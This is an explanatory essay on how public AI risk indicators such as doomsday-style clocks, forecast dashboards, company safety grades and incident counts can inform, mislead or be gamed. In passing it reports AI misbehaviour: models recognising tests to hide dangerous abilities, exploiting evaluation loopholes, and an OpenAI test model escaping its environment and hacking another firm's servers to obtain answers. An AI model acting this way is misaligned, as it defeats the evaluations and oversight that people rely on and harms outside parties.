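# Public AI risk indicators: what makes them informative, misleading or open to gaming

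## What public AI risk indicators are and why people want them

Public AI risk indicators are numbers, grades and coloured levels that research groups, universities, companies and governments publish to show how dangerous artificial intelligence is becoming. Their best-known predecessor is the Doomsday Clock, which was created in response to nuclear weapons. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. The *Bulletin* introduced the clock in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight representing the destruction of civilisation. A committee reviews the setting every year. *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in January 2026 the committee moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet. The committee now considers AI along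 with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Several groups have also built indicators for AI alone.

### Basic terms

An indicator is a published measurement that serves as a sign of something nobody can observe directly, much as a temperature of 39°C is a sign of an infection a doctor cannot see. For AI, that something is risk, meaning how likely the technology is to cause serious harm, and how much.

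A composite index merges several indicators into one score under a stated rule. The Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines ten benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI models. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* lists the weights: 30% for agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own), 30% for general knowledge and reasoning over long texts, 20% for coding and 20% for scientific reasoning. A model with 60, 50, 40 and 30 points in those four groups would score 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 47. With equal weights, the same model would score 45.

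A dashboard is a public page of one or more indicators that its owner updates regularly. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), on which four leading AI models forecast the probability of various catastrophes every week.

An alert level is one of a few ordered categories, often coloured or numbered, used to summarise a risk assessment. It leaves out detail so that each level can have a planned response. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) set out six levels, from 0 (white) to 5 (black), for "loss of control", a state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. They modelled the levels partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. They took no position on the current level, but their criteria make the lowest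 levels hard to defend, because Level 1 requires that warning behaviours appear only in research settings, and they write that such behaviours have also appeared in products already in use.

### Four things an indicator can measure

Public AI risk indicators measure different things, and much of the confusion about them comes from treating them as measures of the same thing. Some measure capability, or what a model can do. Others measure safeguards, the precautions that developers and governments take. Incident counts measure harm that has already happened, or at least problems that people have noticed. Expected future harm has to be estimated, by multiplying the probability of each disaster one can think of by the harm it would do, then adding up the results.

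Small probabilities are easy to dismiss, which is why it matters to multiply them by the number of deaths at stake. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the AIRO forecast gave a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the forecast implies an expected toll of at least about 3.8 million deaths if taken at face value, though whether it should be is a separate question.

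A company that ranks high on safeguards can also have models with dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on their safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with an F. The index also describes Anthropic's Mythos system finding thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and writing working exploits for them. The grades measure what a company does about risk rather than how much risk its models pose, so Mistral's F does not mean its models are the most dangerous of the nine.

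Indicators also differ in whether they change before or after harm occurs. The tread depth of a car's tyres is a leading indicator of crashes because it changes beforehand, while new tyres would still help, but plenty of worn tyres never cause a crash. The number of collisions in the past year is a lagging indicator. It involves much less guesswork, but it only rises after a collision has happened.

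Capability scores and safeguard grades are leading indicators for AI. Incident counts are mostly lagging ones, although a run of small incidents may be an early sign of a large one. A count of past catastrophes can't help anticipate an unprecedented one, because it stays at zero until the catastrophe happens. This is why people are interested in putting figures on events that have not happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

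### The kinds now published

Besides the index, forecasts, grades and warning levels already mentioned, there are three other kinds of indicator. The Swiss business school IMD runs the *AI Safety Clock*, a symbolic clock on which midnight represents disaster. It stands at 18 minutes to midnight. Laboratories also publish their own assessments. According to The Decoder, OpenAI sorts its models' capabilities into "High", which under its rules requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them during development. Finally, the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects cases in which AI systems lied, ignored instructions or escaped their users' control. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*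 (2026).

| Kind | Example | Publisher | What it measures | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic clock | AI Safety Clock | IMD | Judged closeness to harm from AI outside human control | At intervals of months; moves in September 2025 and March 2026 |
| Forecast probability | AIRO | Forecasting Research Institute | Probability of catastrophes by given dates | Weekly |
| Benchmark index | Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Models' capability | As new models appear; the firm also revises the scale from time to time |
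| Company grade | AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Developers' safety practices | Twice a year |
| Laboratory measurement | "High" and "Critical" ratings | OpenAI | Dangerous capabilities of its own models | When the company assesses a model |
| Incident count | Loss of Control Observatory | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Reported misbehaviour in actual use | Monthly totals |
| Warning level | Levels 0 to 5 | Institute for Security and Technology | Signs of loss of control | No reading accompanied the proposal |

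Of the seven publishers, only OpenAI has a full view of the systems it reports on, and it also has the most to lose from a bad result. In the warning levels, "loss of control" means a condition that people cannot undo, but the Observatory's cases include an assistant that disregarded its user, so a rise in its count does not directly measure progress through the warning levels.

### Two projects close to government

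The research organisation RAND is building an indicator for a narrower danger. AI tools that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate help drug developers, but they could also help someone make a pathogen that evades immunity. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience earlier rated 57 leading tools of this type, marking 13 Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, for case-by-case follow-up. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* is to follow that one-time assessment with continuously updated ratings of tools' capabilities, how easily people can get hold of them, and their potential for misuse. Automated web searches will eventually find new tools, a specialised language model will read their technical descriptions and do a preliminary screening, and experts will review what it flags.

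RAND plans a public website with summaries and charts, and will reserve the detailed dashboards for trusted government audiences. The restriction is easy to understand, since a precise ranking of the most dangerous biological tools would also help people who want to misuse them. But outsiders will have to take the summaries largely on trust. RAND also plans a calculator that tool makers can use to rate their own work, and specifies that the result will not be a safety certificate.

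In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a team under Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy argued that the number of people who use a general-purpose AI model, which they call "reach", should help to decide whether it poses "systemic risk". This legal category in the EU's AI Act brings extra duties. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises the reasoning: a model with unremarkable abilities can still do damage if it slightly misleads millions of people every day. Providers would submit monthly user numbers, which most already track, and the European AI Office would add these up and compare them with a threshold. Providers with only a few thousand users would not have to report. The Act already lists reach as a possible ground for classification, and the study proposes a method for applying it.

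Reach is attractive as an indicator because it is a plain count, but it measures only exposure. The definition covers people who interact with a model directly, so it leaves out people harmed by someone else's use of it, such as the targets of fraud. Reach would also be very low for a model that its developer judged too dangerous for general release and gave to only a few partners. It can complement a measure of capability but would be a poor substitute for one.

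### The case for publishing

People want public AI risk indicators partly because outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI companies. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security professionals. One key finding, according to Cybersecurity Dive, was that the government has no means of verifying what the leading laboratories claim about their models. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked into another AI company's servers to get the answers. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report on the incident admitted to earlier cheating, and that this case came to light only because it harmed an outside company. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. Days later, the *Financial Times* reported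 that the company had dismantled the team that makes such assessments, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026).

An indicator does not by itself make AI companies disclose more. Only five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and reviewers had to rely on public material for the other four. Indicators that make new information public are therefore more useful to the public than those that rearrange what companies have already chosen to disclose.

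Expert estimates of AI risk are hard to compare because they cover different events, dates and conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 2% by 2050. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gives more than 10% within a decade for the death of all humans. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says 50% for superintelligent AI, according to Newsroom America. A regularly published forecast with a fixed definition removes this source of confusion and lets readers see whether the estimate is changing.

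The prospect of a slowdown in AI development is another reason people want public indicators. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI development. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down and set out a plan for companies and governments. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause if competitors in several countries also stop. But the Future of Life Institute observes that the proposals do not define what would trigger or lift a pause. Any such agreement needs a measurement that rivals accept, and a secret one seems unlikely to win the public's confidence.

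The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Supporters of indicators hope that a steady supply of partial evidence will make that choice better informed.

### The case against

A number can look more exact than the knowledge behind it. IMD moved its clock forward by four minutes in September 2025, the largest step since the launch, and IMD (2026) announced a further two the following March. A minute on this clock has no defined size, so we can't say whether risk rose twice as much the first time. IMD fairly describes its figures as highlighting trends and prompting discussion, not as definitive predictions, but that description appears some way down the page from the clock face. *Open Problems in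 Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a broader unsolved question, which is how to present risk estimates so that people can use them without losing sight of the uncertainty. Indicators also have to condense a lot of information, since MIT's risk database alone holds more than 1,700 entries.

A reassuring number may do more damage than a vague one. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A good test result would then partly reflect the model's skill at recognising tests. Averages can also hide poor worst-case results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on 19 benchmarks and found that worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than average scores.

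Critics also worry about the opposite reaction, alarm. On 10 September 2026 AIRO's dashboard put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% within twelve months and 6% by 2050, so a headline could use the first figure to reassure readers or the second to alarm them. IMD and Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago and a member of the *Bulletin*, hope for a different response. IMD replies that its clock exists to raise awareness, not alarm, and Holz welcomed talk of a 10% chance of extinction because the world could at last discuss the danger.

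The last objection is that people, and perhaps models, will try to improve the score without reducing the risk. The AI Safety Index's 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. There are reasons to reward both, but a company can do either without changing anything about its models. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Keeping the scoring method secret would make gaming harder, and IMD keeps the dashboard behind its clock proprietary. But this also prevents anyone outside IMD from checking how it decides how far a news development should move the clock.

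## When a reading tells the public something about risk

A reading is a single published value of an indicator, such as 85 seconds to midnight or a grade of C+. It is informative about risk if it measures a stated quantity, is more likely when the danger is high than when it is low (or the reverse, for a reassuring reading), and could change someone's decision.

The water gauge on a river that sometimes floods meets all three conditions. It shows the height of the water above a fixed mark, high readings are much more common just before a flood than at other times, and people who live on the bank can respond by moving their cars uphill. The symbolic clocks and dials that people publish for AI look like similar instruments, so they are good cases for trying out the definition.

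### How far a reading should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how well a reading separates high danger from low. It is the probability of the reading if the danger is high, divided by its probability if the danger is low.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger from AI is high. A warning sign then appears in laboratory tests. Such a sign would appear 60% of the time if the danger were high and 30% of the time if it were low. Out of 10,000 situations that fit what the reader knew beforehand, the danger would be high in 200 and low in 9,800. The sign would appear in 120 of the 200 and in 2,940 of the 9,800, so the danger would be high in 120 of the 3,060 situations with a sign, or 3.9%. The reader can get the same answer faster by multiplying the starting odds of 2 to 98 by the likelihood ratio of 2 (60% divided by 30%), which gives 4 to 98.

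The sign nearly doubles the reader's estimate, but the danger is still probably low. Readers can easily mistake the sign's appearance in 60% of dangerous cases for a 60% chance of danger.

| What the reader sees | Probability if danger is high | Probability if danger is low | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning sign appears | 60% | 30% | 2 | 3.9% |
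| The warning sign does not appear | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 1.2% |
| A gauge rises that would rise equally often either way | 60% | 60% | 1 | 2% |
| A model passes a safety test that it can recognise | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 2.2% |

The figures are only illustrative. An indicator that would rise equally often in both cases leaves the estimate at 2%, however large the rise. Such a reading is uninformative, but it doesn't mislead a reader who understands it.

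A misleading reading moves people's estimates of risk in the wrong direction. In the table's last row, dangerous models pass the safety test slightly more often than harmless ones because they are better at noticing that they are being tested. A pass should therefore make the reader a little more worried. Most people would instead lower their estimate of the risk, which leaves them worse informed than if nobody had published the result.

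In the example, 2,940 of the 3,060 warnings, or 96%, are false alarms, given when the danger is low. The sign is still informative, because a reader who knows the likelihood ratio will raise their estimate of the chance that the danger is high, but only to 3.9%. It becomes misleading only if its publisher or the press treats each warning as proof that the danger is high.

Several weak signs can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Six independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the estimate from 2% to 57%. Six websites that react to the same news story count as one sign, and someone who has already read the story learns very little from any of them.

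### How a reading can change a decision

Suppose a government can buy a precaution for $3 billion that would prevent $100 billion of damage if the danger is high and achieve nothing if it is low. The precaution is worth buying when the probability of high danger is above 3%, so at 2% the government should not buy it. If the warning sign appears, the probability rises to 3.9% and the government should buy the precaution. If the sign doesn't appear, the probability falls to 1.2% and the government still should not buy it.

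A government that follows the sign loses $1.72 billion on average, counting both the precaution and the damage it fails to prevent. It would lose $2 billion by never acting and $3 billion by always acting. The sign is therefore worth about $280 million, even though 96% of its warnings are false. If the precaution cost $10 billion, this government would not act even after a warning, so the sign would be worth nothing to it.

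### The Doomsday Clock

The artist Martyl Langsdorf designed the Doomsday Clock for a magazine cover and put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the hand in 1949, from seven minutes to three, after news of the Soviet atomic test. He consulted colleagues, but he was responsible for every move until he died in 1973, when the *Bulletin*'s board of directors took over. The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, now sets the clock in consultation with sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates.

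The board sets the Doomsday Clock by judging whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. It has no formula, and Rachel Bronson, then the *Bulletin*'s president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that a computer does not generate the time.

It is harder to find out what quantity the clock shows. In a 2021 interview, reprinted in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), Bronson said it represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes it as the time humanity has left to avert one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) calls it an indicator of the world's "vulnerability". A world with thousands of missiles on alert is very vulnerable, but war may be unlikely if its leaders are cautious.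 The public also can't work out how high the risk is from a judgement that this year is worse than last.

A minute on the clock also has no fixed size. The Soviet bomb moved the hand by four minutes, while everything that happened in 2025 moved it by four seconds. That difference is better explained by the board running out of room than by the bomb mattering sixty times as much. When the clock stood at three minutes, Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* objected that it "doesn't actually measure anything". The article added that the arbitrary starting point had left little space for bad news, so the board might have to start moving the hand in seconds. The board has since done so, going from two minutes to 100 seconds in 2020 and 90 in 2023. It had the opposite problem in 1991, when it wanted to celebrate the end of the Cold War and chose 17 minutes, which was outside the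 part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn.

People nevertheless compare Doomsday Clock settings across decades. *85 Seconds to Disaster*, a recent newsletter piece by the Canadian politician Charlie Angus (2026), contrasts today's setting with the seven minutes shown during the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison more naturally suggests that the clock missed the crisis than that the world is now about five times closer to catastrophe than it was in October 1962. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the crisis a near-catastrophe but lists no move for it. The next change came a year later, away from midnight, after the two superpowers signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In the clock's defence, it tracks slow changes in the world's condition, and no editor could have reset a magazine cover in time for a thirteen-day crisis. But for the same reason, the public should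 not expect the clock to warn them of an emergency.

The direction of the clock's moves is more informative. By 2022 its keepers had moved it 24 times, eight of them backwards, and Bronson told The Walrus that backward moves tend to result from arms control agreements. Such agreements are probably more common when the risk of nuclear war is falling, so a backward move was some evidence of falling risk, at least while the clock covered only nuclear weapons.

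In 2007 the board that sets the Doomsday Clock began to count climate change and new technologies as well as nuclear war. In January 2026 its reasons included the use of AI by the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces, President Trump's cancellation of an executive order on AI safety, and the possibility of AI-designed pathogens. It also cited the expiry of the last major US-Russian nuclear arms treaty and record levels of carbon dioxide. The board gave one setting for all these dangers. If the danger from AI had doubled while the danger of nuclear war fell, the hand might not have moved, so the setting gives almost no information about AI in particular. The setting also goes out of date between announcements. Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) gives January 2027 for the next one, so anyone who consults the clock in December 2026 gets a judgement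 made before most of the year's AI news.

Nobody can test the Doomsday Clock against humanity's survival, because no setting corresponds to a yearly probability of catastrophe. Berezow (2018), in *Doomsday Watchers Gleeful that It's Two Minutes to Apocalypse*, joked that there must be something wrong with the clock because it has been around since 1947 and "we're still here". Survival is weaker evidence than this suggests. If the chance of catastrophe had been 1% every year, humanity would have had a 49% chance of getting from 1947 to 2018 without one. At 10% a year, the chance would have been less than one in a thousand, so survival does count against very high estimates.

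The war in Ukraine shows how much freedom this gives the board. It did not move the clock when Russia invaded in February 2022, and Bronson explained that the board had already taken the rising tensions into account. The following January it moved the clock ten seconds closer to midnight, largely because of the war. Both decisions may have been sensible, since the war had become more dangerous in the meantime, but the board could have explained the opposite decisions just as easily.

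The 2026 statement recommends that governments resume talks on nuclear arsenals, prevent the creation of "mirror" bacteria that could evade natural defences, and agree on limits to AI in nuclear command systems. These proposals have reasons behind them, but they would be equally good or bad whether the clock was set at 89 seconds or 80.

### The AI Safety Clock

IMD's clock at least covers only AI. IMD (2024) openly modelled it on the Doomsday Clock and set it at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. It moved to 26 minutes that December, 24 in February 2025, 20 in September 2025 and 18 in March 2026, and was still at 18 in early September 2026.

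IMD assesses AI on three dimensions: sophistication (how well it reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it works without human input) and execution (its ability to act on the physical world, infrastructure and weapons). The clock's dashboard follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their judgement. IMD describes the result as a blend of "quantitative metrics with qualitative insights and expert opinions". That description does not specify how much each dimension counts. When IMD (2025) tabulated the clock's first year, it gave each dimension a column but filled the columns with phrases such as "Enterprise-scale deployment of agents" instead of scores. Readers therefore cannot tell how much developments in weapons or office software contributed to the four-minute jump that September.

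The weights matter because IMD argues that even a very sophisticated and autonomous system poses only a limited risk if it cannot act on the world. That suggests multiplying the scores for each dimension, so that a low score on one keeps the total low. Adding them would let rapid progress in reasoning alone move the clock forward. The two methods could give quite different times from the same evidence.

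Midnight is also hard to identify. It is the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning very capable AI that acts without human oversight, *could* inflict significant harm. No one can observe the moment when harm becomes possible. If the clock reached midnight and no harm followed, IMD could correctly reply that harm had only become possible.

IMD does not offer its clock as a prediction, and the clock's minutes have no defined size. The hand advanced 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and people used to ordinary clocks may assume it will keep that pace and reach midnight in about August 2028, but the readings don't support that forecast. The lack of a defined unit also makes it hard to compare clocks. In February 2026, when IMD's clock stood at 20 minutes to midnight, the website INHUMAIN.AI put its own *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) at eight. Because the two clocks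 share no unit, the 12-minute difference gives no grounds for correcting either.

Much of the evidence IMD gave for moving the clock in March 2026 could have appeared even if AI were safe. IMD pointed to four major model releases in 25 days, which could happen just as easily if developers had solved the problem of control. It also mentioned job cuts at the payments company Block and the greater exposure of women's jobs to automation. Those are serious matters, but they have a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the danger that the clock is supposed to track. Other items on the list are better evidence. In a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, AI models in simulated nuclear crises used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, which we would expect less often from reliably cautious systems. A reader who sees only the clock's reading of "18 minutes" cannot separate the two kinds of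 evidence.

All four of the clock's moves so far have been forward. This may accurately reflect a steadily growing danger, but it makes each new forward move less informative. Suppose IMD would move the hand forward at 95% of its updates if the danger were high and at 80% if it were low. For someone who put the probability of high danger at 2%, another forward move would raise it only to 2.4%, while an update without one would lower it to 0.5%. IMD accepts that good regulation could turn the clock back, and a backward move would deserve more attention than any reading it has published.

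IMD has taken one useful step towards making its clock testable. In March it named some developments that would probably drive the clock's next move, including AI agents that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, and models that plan over long periods or coordinate with other AI systems. It did not specify how many agents there would have to be or how far ahead the models would have to plan. The escape of OpenAI's test model in July seems closer to uncontrolled AI than most of the developments on the March list, but the clock had not moved by early September. Outsiders could not tell whether IMD thought the incident unimportant or had not yet assessed it.

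### The Skynet-O-Meter

The Bot Report's *Skynet-O-Meter* (2026) has the opposite problem, because it changes almost constantly. Named after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, it is a gauge from 0 to 100 on an AI news site, with hourly readings and five levels: Chill, Restless, Uneasy, Feverish and Judgment Day. On the morning of 7 December 2026 it stood at 63, or Feverish, up 37 points from a day earlier. Over the week it had ranged from 26 to 76.

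The site explains its levels and formula and provides a record of past scores. This openness is useful, and it is more than IMD allows. But the formula explains only how the site calculates a score. The gauge is meant to show how nervous humanity should be about AI today, and there is no correct level of nervousness to check the score against.

A reading that regularly makes large jumps cannot sensibly be a probability of disaster. Someone who expects to be more worried tomorrow should already be more worried today, and this limits how much a sound probability can move. If it starts at *p*, the squares of its daily changes, added up until the question is settled, should average no more than *p* × (1 − *p*). For a starting probability of 0.26, that limit is 0.19. A one-day jump from 0.26 to 0.63 adds 0.14 (0.37 squared) to the total. A good forecaster may make one such jump after extraordinary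 news, but a forecaster who makes them regularly is overreacting.

The danger from AI depends mostly on what models can do, who has access to them and which precautions are in place. These rarely change much overnight, but the news does. On 7 December the site led with Dario Amodei's support for a global pause in AI development if China joined in, and it also carried an interview in which OpenAI's chief scientist called for a stopping point. The score is more plausibly a measure of how alarming the day's AI news is than of the danger itself. It might help someone decide whether to read the news that morning, but it would be a poor reason to change one's mind about a law, since a voter who checked on Sunday and again on Monday would have seen very different scores.

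The AI Dominance Monitor, a minor website that also scores AI from 0 to 100, describes what some of its scores mean in a way that critics can check. The two clocks and the Skynet-O-Meter offer nothing comparable. At 50, AI is significant but humans keep dominant control; at 75, AI operates at scale and frequently bypasses humans; at 90, its dominance is nearly total. Only confirmed events and data are supposed to change the score, so a headline about what AI might do to jobs should have no effect. "Frequently" is still vague, and nobody should treat the site as an authority. But if the score reached 75 while people were still approving nearly everything that AI systems did, a critic could cite the definition to argue that the score was wrong.

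### The defence that clocks are symbols

In *The Trouble with Doomsday*, Rühle (2017) complained that the Doomsday Clock is not accurate scientific forecasting. Its keepers do not dispute this, and Bronson called it a symbol. She told Esquire Singapore that it captures the imagination because it is simple and blunt, whereas science can put people off. She said the *Bulletin* asks its experts to set aside all nuance and decide whether things are getting better or worse, which she described as very uncomfortable. IMD likewise calls its clock a "metaphorical risk gauge".

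Few people will read a long report on arms control, but many will notice that the Doomsday Clock has moved, and some will go on to read the reasons. Whether alarming readings lead people to act or to give up is an empirical question, and a clock could prompt people to act without measuring anything.

But if the setting is defended as a symbol, its keepers can't consistently use it as evidence too, and they do. The 2026 statement presents 85 seconds as the closest the world has ever been to catastrophe, which is a claim about measured distance. Bronson said of the two-minute setting in 2018 that the board thought things were as dangerous as in 1953, although the 1953 clock took no account of climate change. A symbol also needs attention to succeed, and the clock makes better headlines when its hand moves.

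IMD dismisses most experts' predictions about advanced AI as speculative opinions and describes its own approach as more rigorous, but it declines to predict anything. One of its examples is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who gave a 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. Hinton's figure may well be a guess, but it specifies an event, a period and a condition, so people can compare it with other estimates, argue about it and revise it. Forecasters who publish many such figures for nearer dates also build up a record that others can score. People can't do any of this with "eighteen minutes to midnight", which conveys only a group of experts' opinion that the danger has grown since they last looked. That opinion is as good as their judgement, and they could state it in a sentence without giving a time on a clock.

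## Counts that depend on how hard anyone looks

A count of AI incidents avoids some faults of a symbolic clock, because it has a unit and readers can look up the cases behind it. But it includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. The published number equals the true number multiplied by the detection rate, which is the share of real cases that end up in the count.

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents every month and people report 10% of them, so the count is 100. Then newspapers take an interest, a new website makes reporting easier, and people report 20%. The count doubles to 200, although the number of incidents hasn't changed. If incidents instead double to 2,000 while the share reported falls to 5%, the count stays at 100.

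A count that catches only a small share of incidents can still show a trend if that share stays stable. But a frightening story makes people look harder, so the share tends to change just when the public most wants to consult the count. The Loss of Control Observatory's total nearly doubled between June and July 2026, the month OpenAI's test model escaped. AI systems may have misbehaved more, people may have reported more, or both, and the total alone cannot show which.

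### COVID-19 cases and the number of tests

At the peak of its first wave in April 2020, Britain recorded about 5,000 new COVID-19 cases and 1,000 deaths a day. In mid-October it recorded more than 15,000 cases a day but only about 100 deaths. The two case counts are not comparable, because laboratories in April tested mostly hospital patients, so the count missed most people who were ill at home. By October the government had used a numerical target to expand testing, and most people with symptoms could get a test. Better treatment, younger patients and the delay between infection and death explain some of the thirtyfold fall in deaths per recorded case, but hardly all of it.

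Looking at the share of tests that come back positive is a partial remedy. Suppose a city tests 10,000 people with symptoms in a week and 10% have the virus, which gives 1,000 cases. The next week it tests another 10,000 people with symptoms and again finds 1,000 cases, but it also screens 40,000 office workers, of whom 1% have the virus. The count rises to 1,400, while the share of positive tests falls from 10% to 2.8%. The epidemic appears to be growing by the count and shrinking by the share, though only who got tested has changed. The positive share is most useful when the same kinds of people keep getting tested.

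Hospital admissions depend less on testing policy, since very ill people seek help anyway, but they can still mislead by counting too much. According to an opinion article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, many American hospitals tested every patient on arrival between 2020 and 2022. In one group of four hospitals, about 920 of 51,187 tests on patients without symptoms (1.8%) were positive. Many of these patients had come in for something else, such as a broken hip. Their number rose when more of the virus was circulating, so "COVID hospitalisations" partly measured how common the infection was rather than how many people it had made seriously ill.

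The best remedy was to test people at random. From 2020 to 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics tested members of randomly chosen households, whether or not they felt ill. If 100 people out of a random 10,000 have the virus, about 1% of the population has it, give or take 0.2 percentage points, however many other people get tested. In late March 2022 the survey put infections in England at about one person in 13, the highest level of the pandemic. Days later the government ended free testing for most people, which would have reduced recorded cases even if infections had not fallen. The survey could still be used to track infections. Its drawbacks were its cost, a delay before results appeared, and the refusal of some households to take part.

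Wastewater also contains virus from people who never take a test. It is cheap to sample and can show whether infections are rising. But it gives only a rough estimate of how many people are infected, because people shed different amounts of virus and rain dilutes the samples.

### What the dashboards showed

Few public COVID-19 dashboards gave readers the figures needed to correct a case curve. *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards* (Ivanković, Barbazza and colleagues, 2021) examined 158 dashboards from 53 countries. In May and June 2020, the team collected 265 by asking one another and international networks of health researchers for examples and following up further leads. They then removed duplicates, unsuitable sites and those in languages nobody on the team could read.

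In July, 17 specialists in health-care data each reviewed between 5 and 12 dashboards. They scored each dashboard from 1 to 5 for "actionability", meaning how well it met a specific need for information and got that information to people who could use it. After comparing their reasons in a workshop, they changed a quarter of the scores.

Confirmed cases appeared on 95% of the dashboards, the number of tests on 51% and the share of positive tests on 27%. At least 107 dashboards therefore showed cases without the share of positive tests. A quarter of all the dashboards did not name their data sources, and nearly half had no text explaining the quality or meaning of the data.

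The panel rated 20 of the 158 dashboards, or 13%, as highly actionable. Their makers knew their audience, kept the amount of information manageable and explained their sources and methods. They also marked policy decisions on the trend lines, gave local figures, broke the population down into groups such as age bands, and explained in words what each trend meant.

These ratings are expert opinions from a single month, and Ivanković and colleagues did not test whether anyone acted on what the dashboards showed. A dashboard can also be actionable without being accurate. Of the seven features, only the explanation of sources and methods has much to do with the detection rate, so a dashboard could show a local, colour-coded and clearly narrated case curve that mostly followed the number of tests.

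### Measles in 2026

Outsiders can estimate a detection rate from deaths, as the American measles outbreak of 2026 shows. In mid-October, Pennsylvania's dashboard showed 1,260 cases, and coroners had linked six deaths to the disease. In *Numerators Without Denominators*, the infectious-disease physician Amesh Adalja (2026) used those deaths to estimate total infections. Measles kills between one and three of every thousand people it infects, so six deaths imply at least 2,000 infections, and about 6,000 at the more typical rate of one in a thousand. The state was therefore detecting between 21% and 63% of infections, probably nearer 21%.

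The hospitalisation rate also suggested that the count was too low. Pennsylvania had 238 hospitalisations, or 19% of its recorded cases, against about 10% nationally. As Adalja points out, measles is not twice as severe in Pennsylvania as elsewhere. More likely, the state was missing more of its mild cases.

Estimates from so few deaths are rough. At one death per thousand infections, chance variation means that six deaths could result from anywhere between about 2,200 and 13,000 infections. The number of deaths was also disputed. The state officially recognised five, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal health agency, recognised only two in the whole country. The CDC accepts a measles death only after a federal review of the death certificate. Two deaths would imply between 700 and 2,000 infections nationally, but doctors had already confirmed 4,410. Serious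 outcomes are harder to miss than mild ones, but their count still depends on how officials classify them.

By 9 November the CDC had confirmed 5,182 measles cases. Adalja (2026), in *The Count Is the Floor*, thought the true number was probably above 20,000, which would mean that about a quarter of cases were detected. George Washington University's *New Evidence Suggests Measles is Spreading Silently in the U.S* (2026) reports that viral sequencing suggested an outbreak in Arizona and Utah was at least 6.5 times larger than the official figure.

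Pennsylvania's reported cases then seemed to slow. Adalja doubted that anyone could tell whether the slowdown was real, because many people in the state's Amish and Mennonite communities get tested only if they need medical care. In a starker example, he says the American Ebola count will stay at zero because the government has chosen to quarantine exposed Americans in Kenya.

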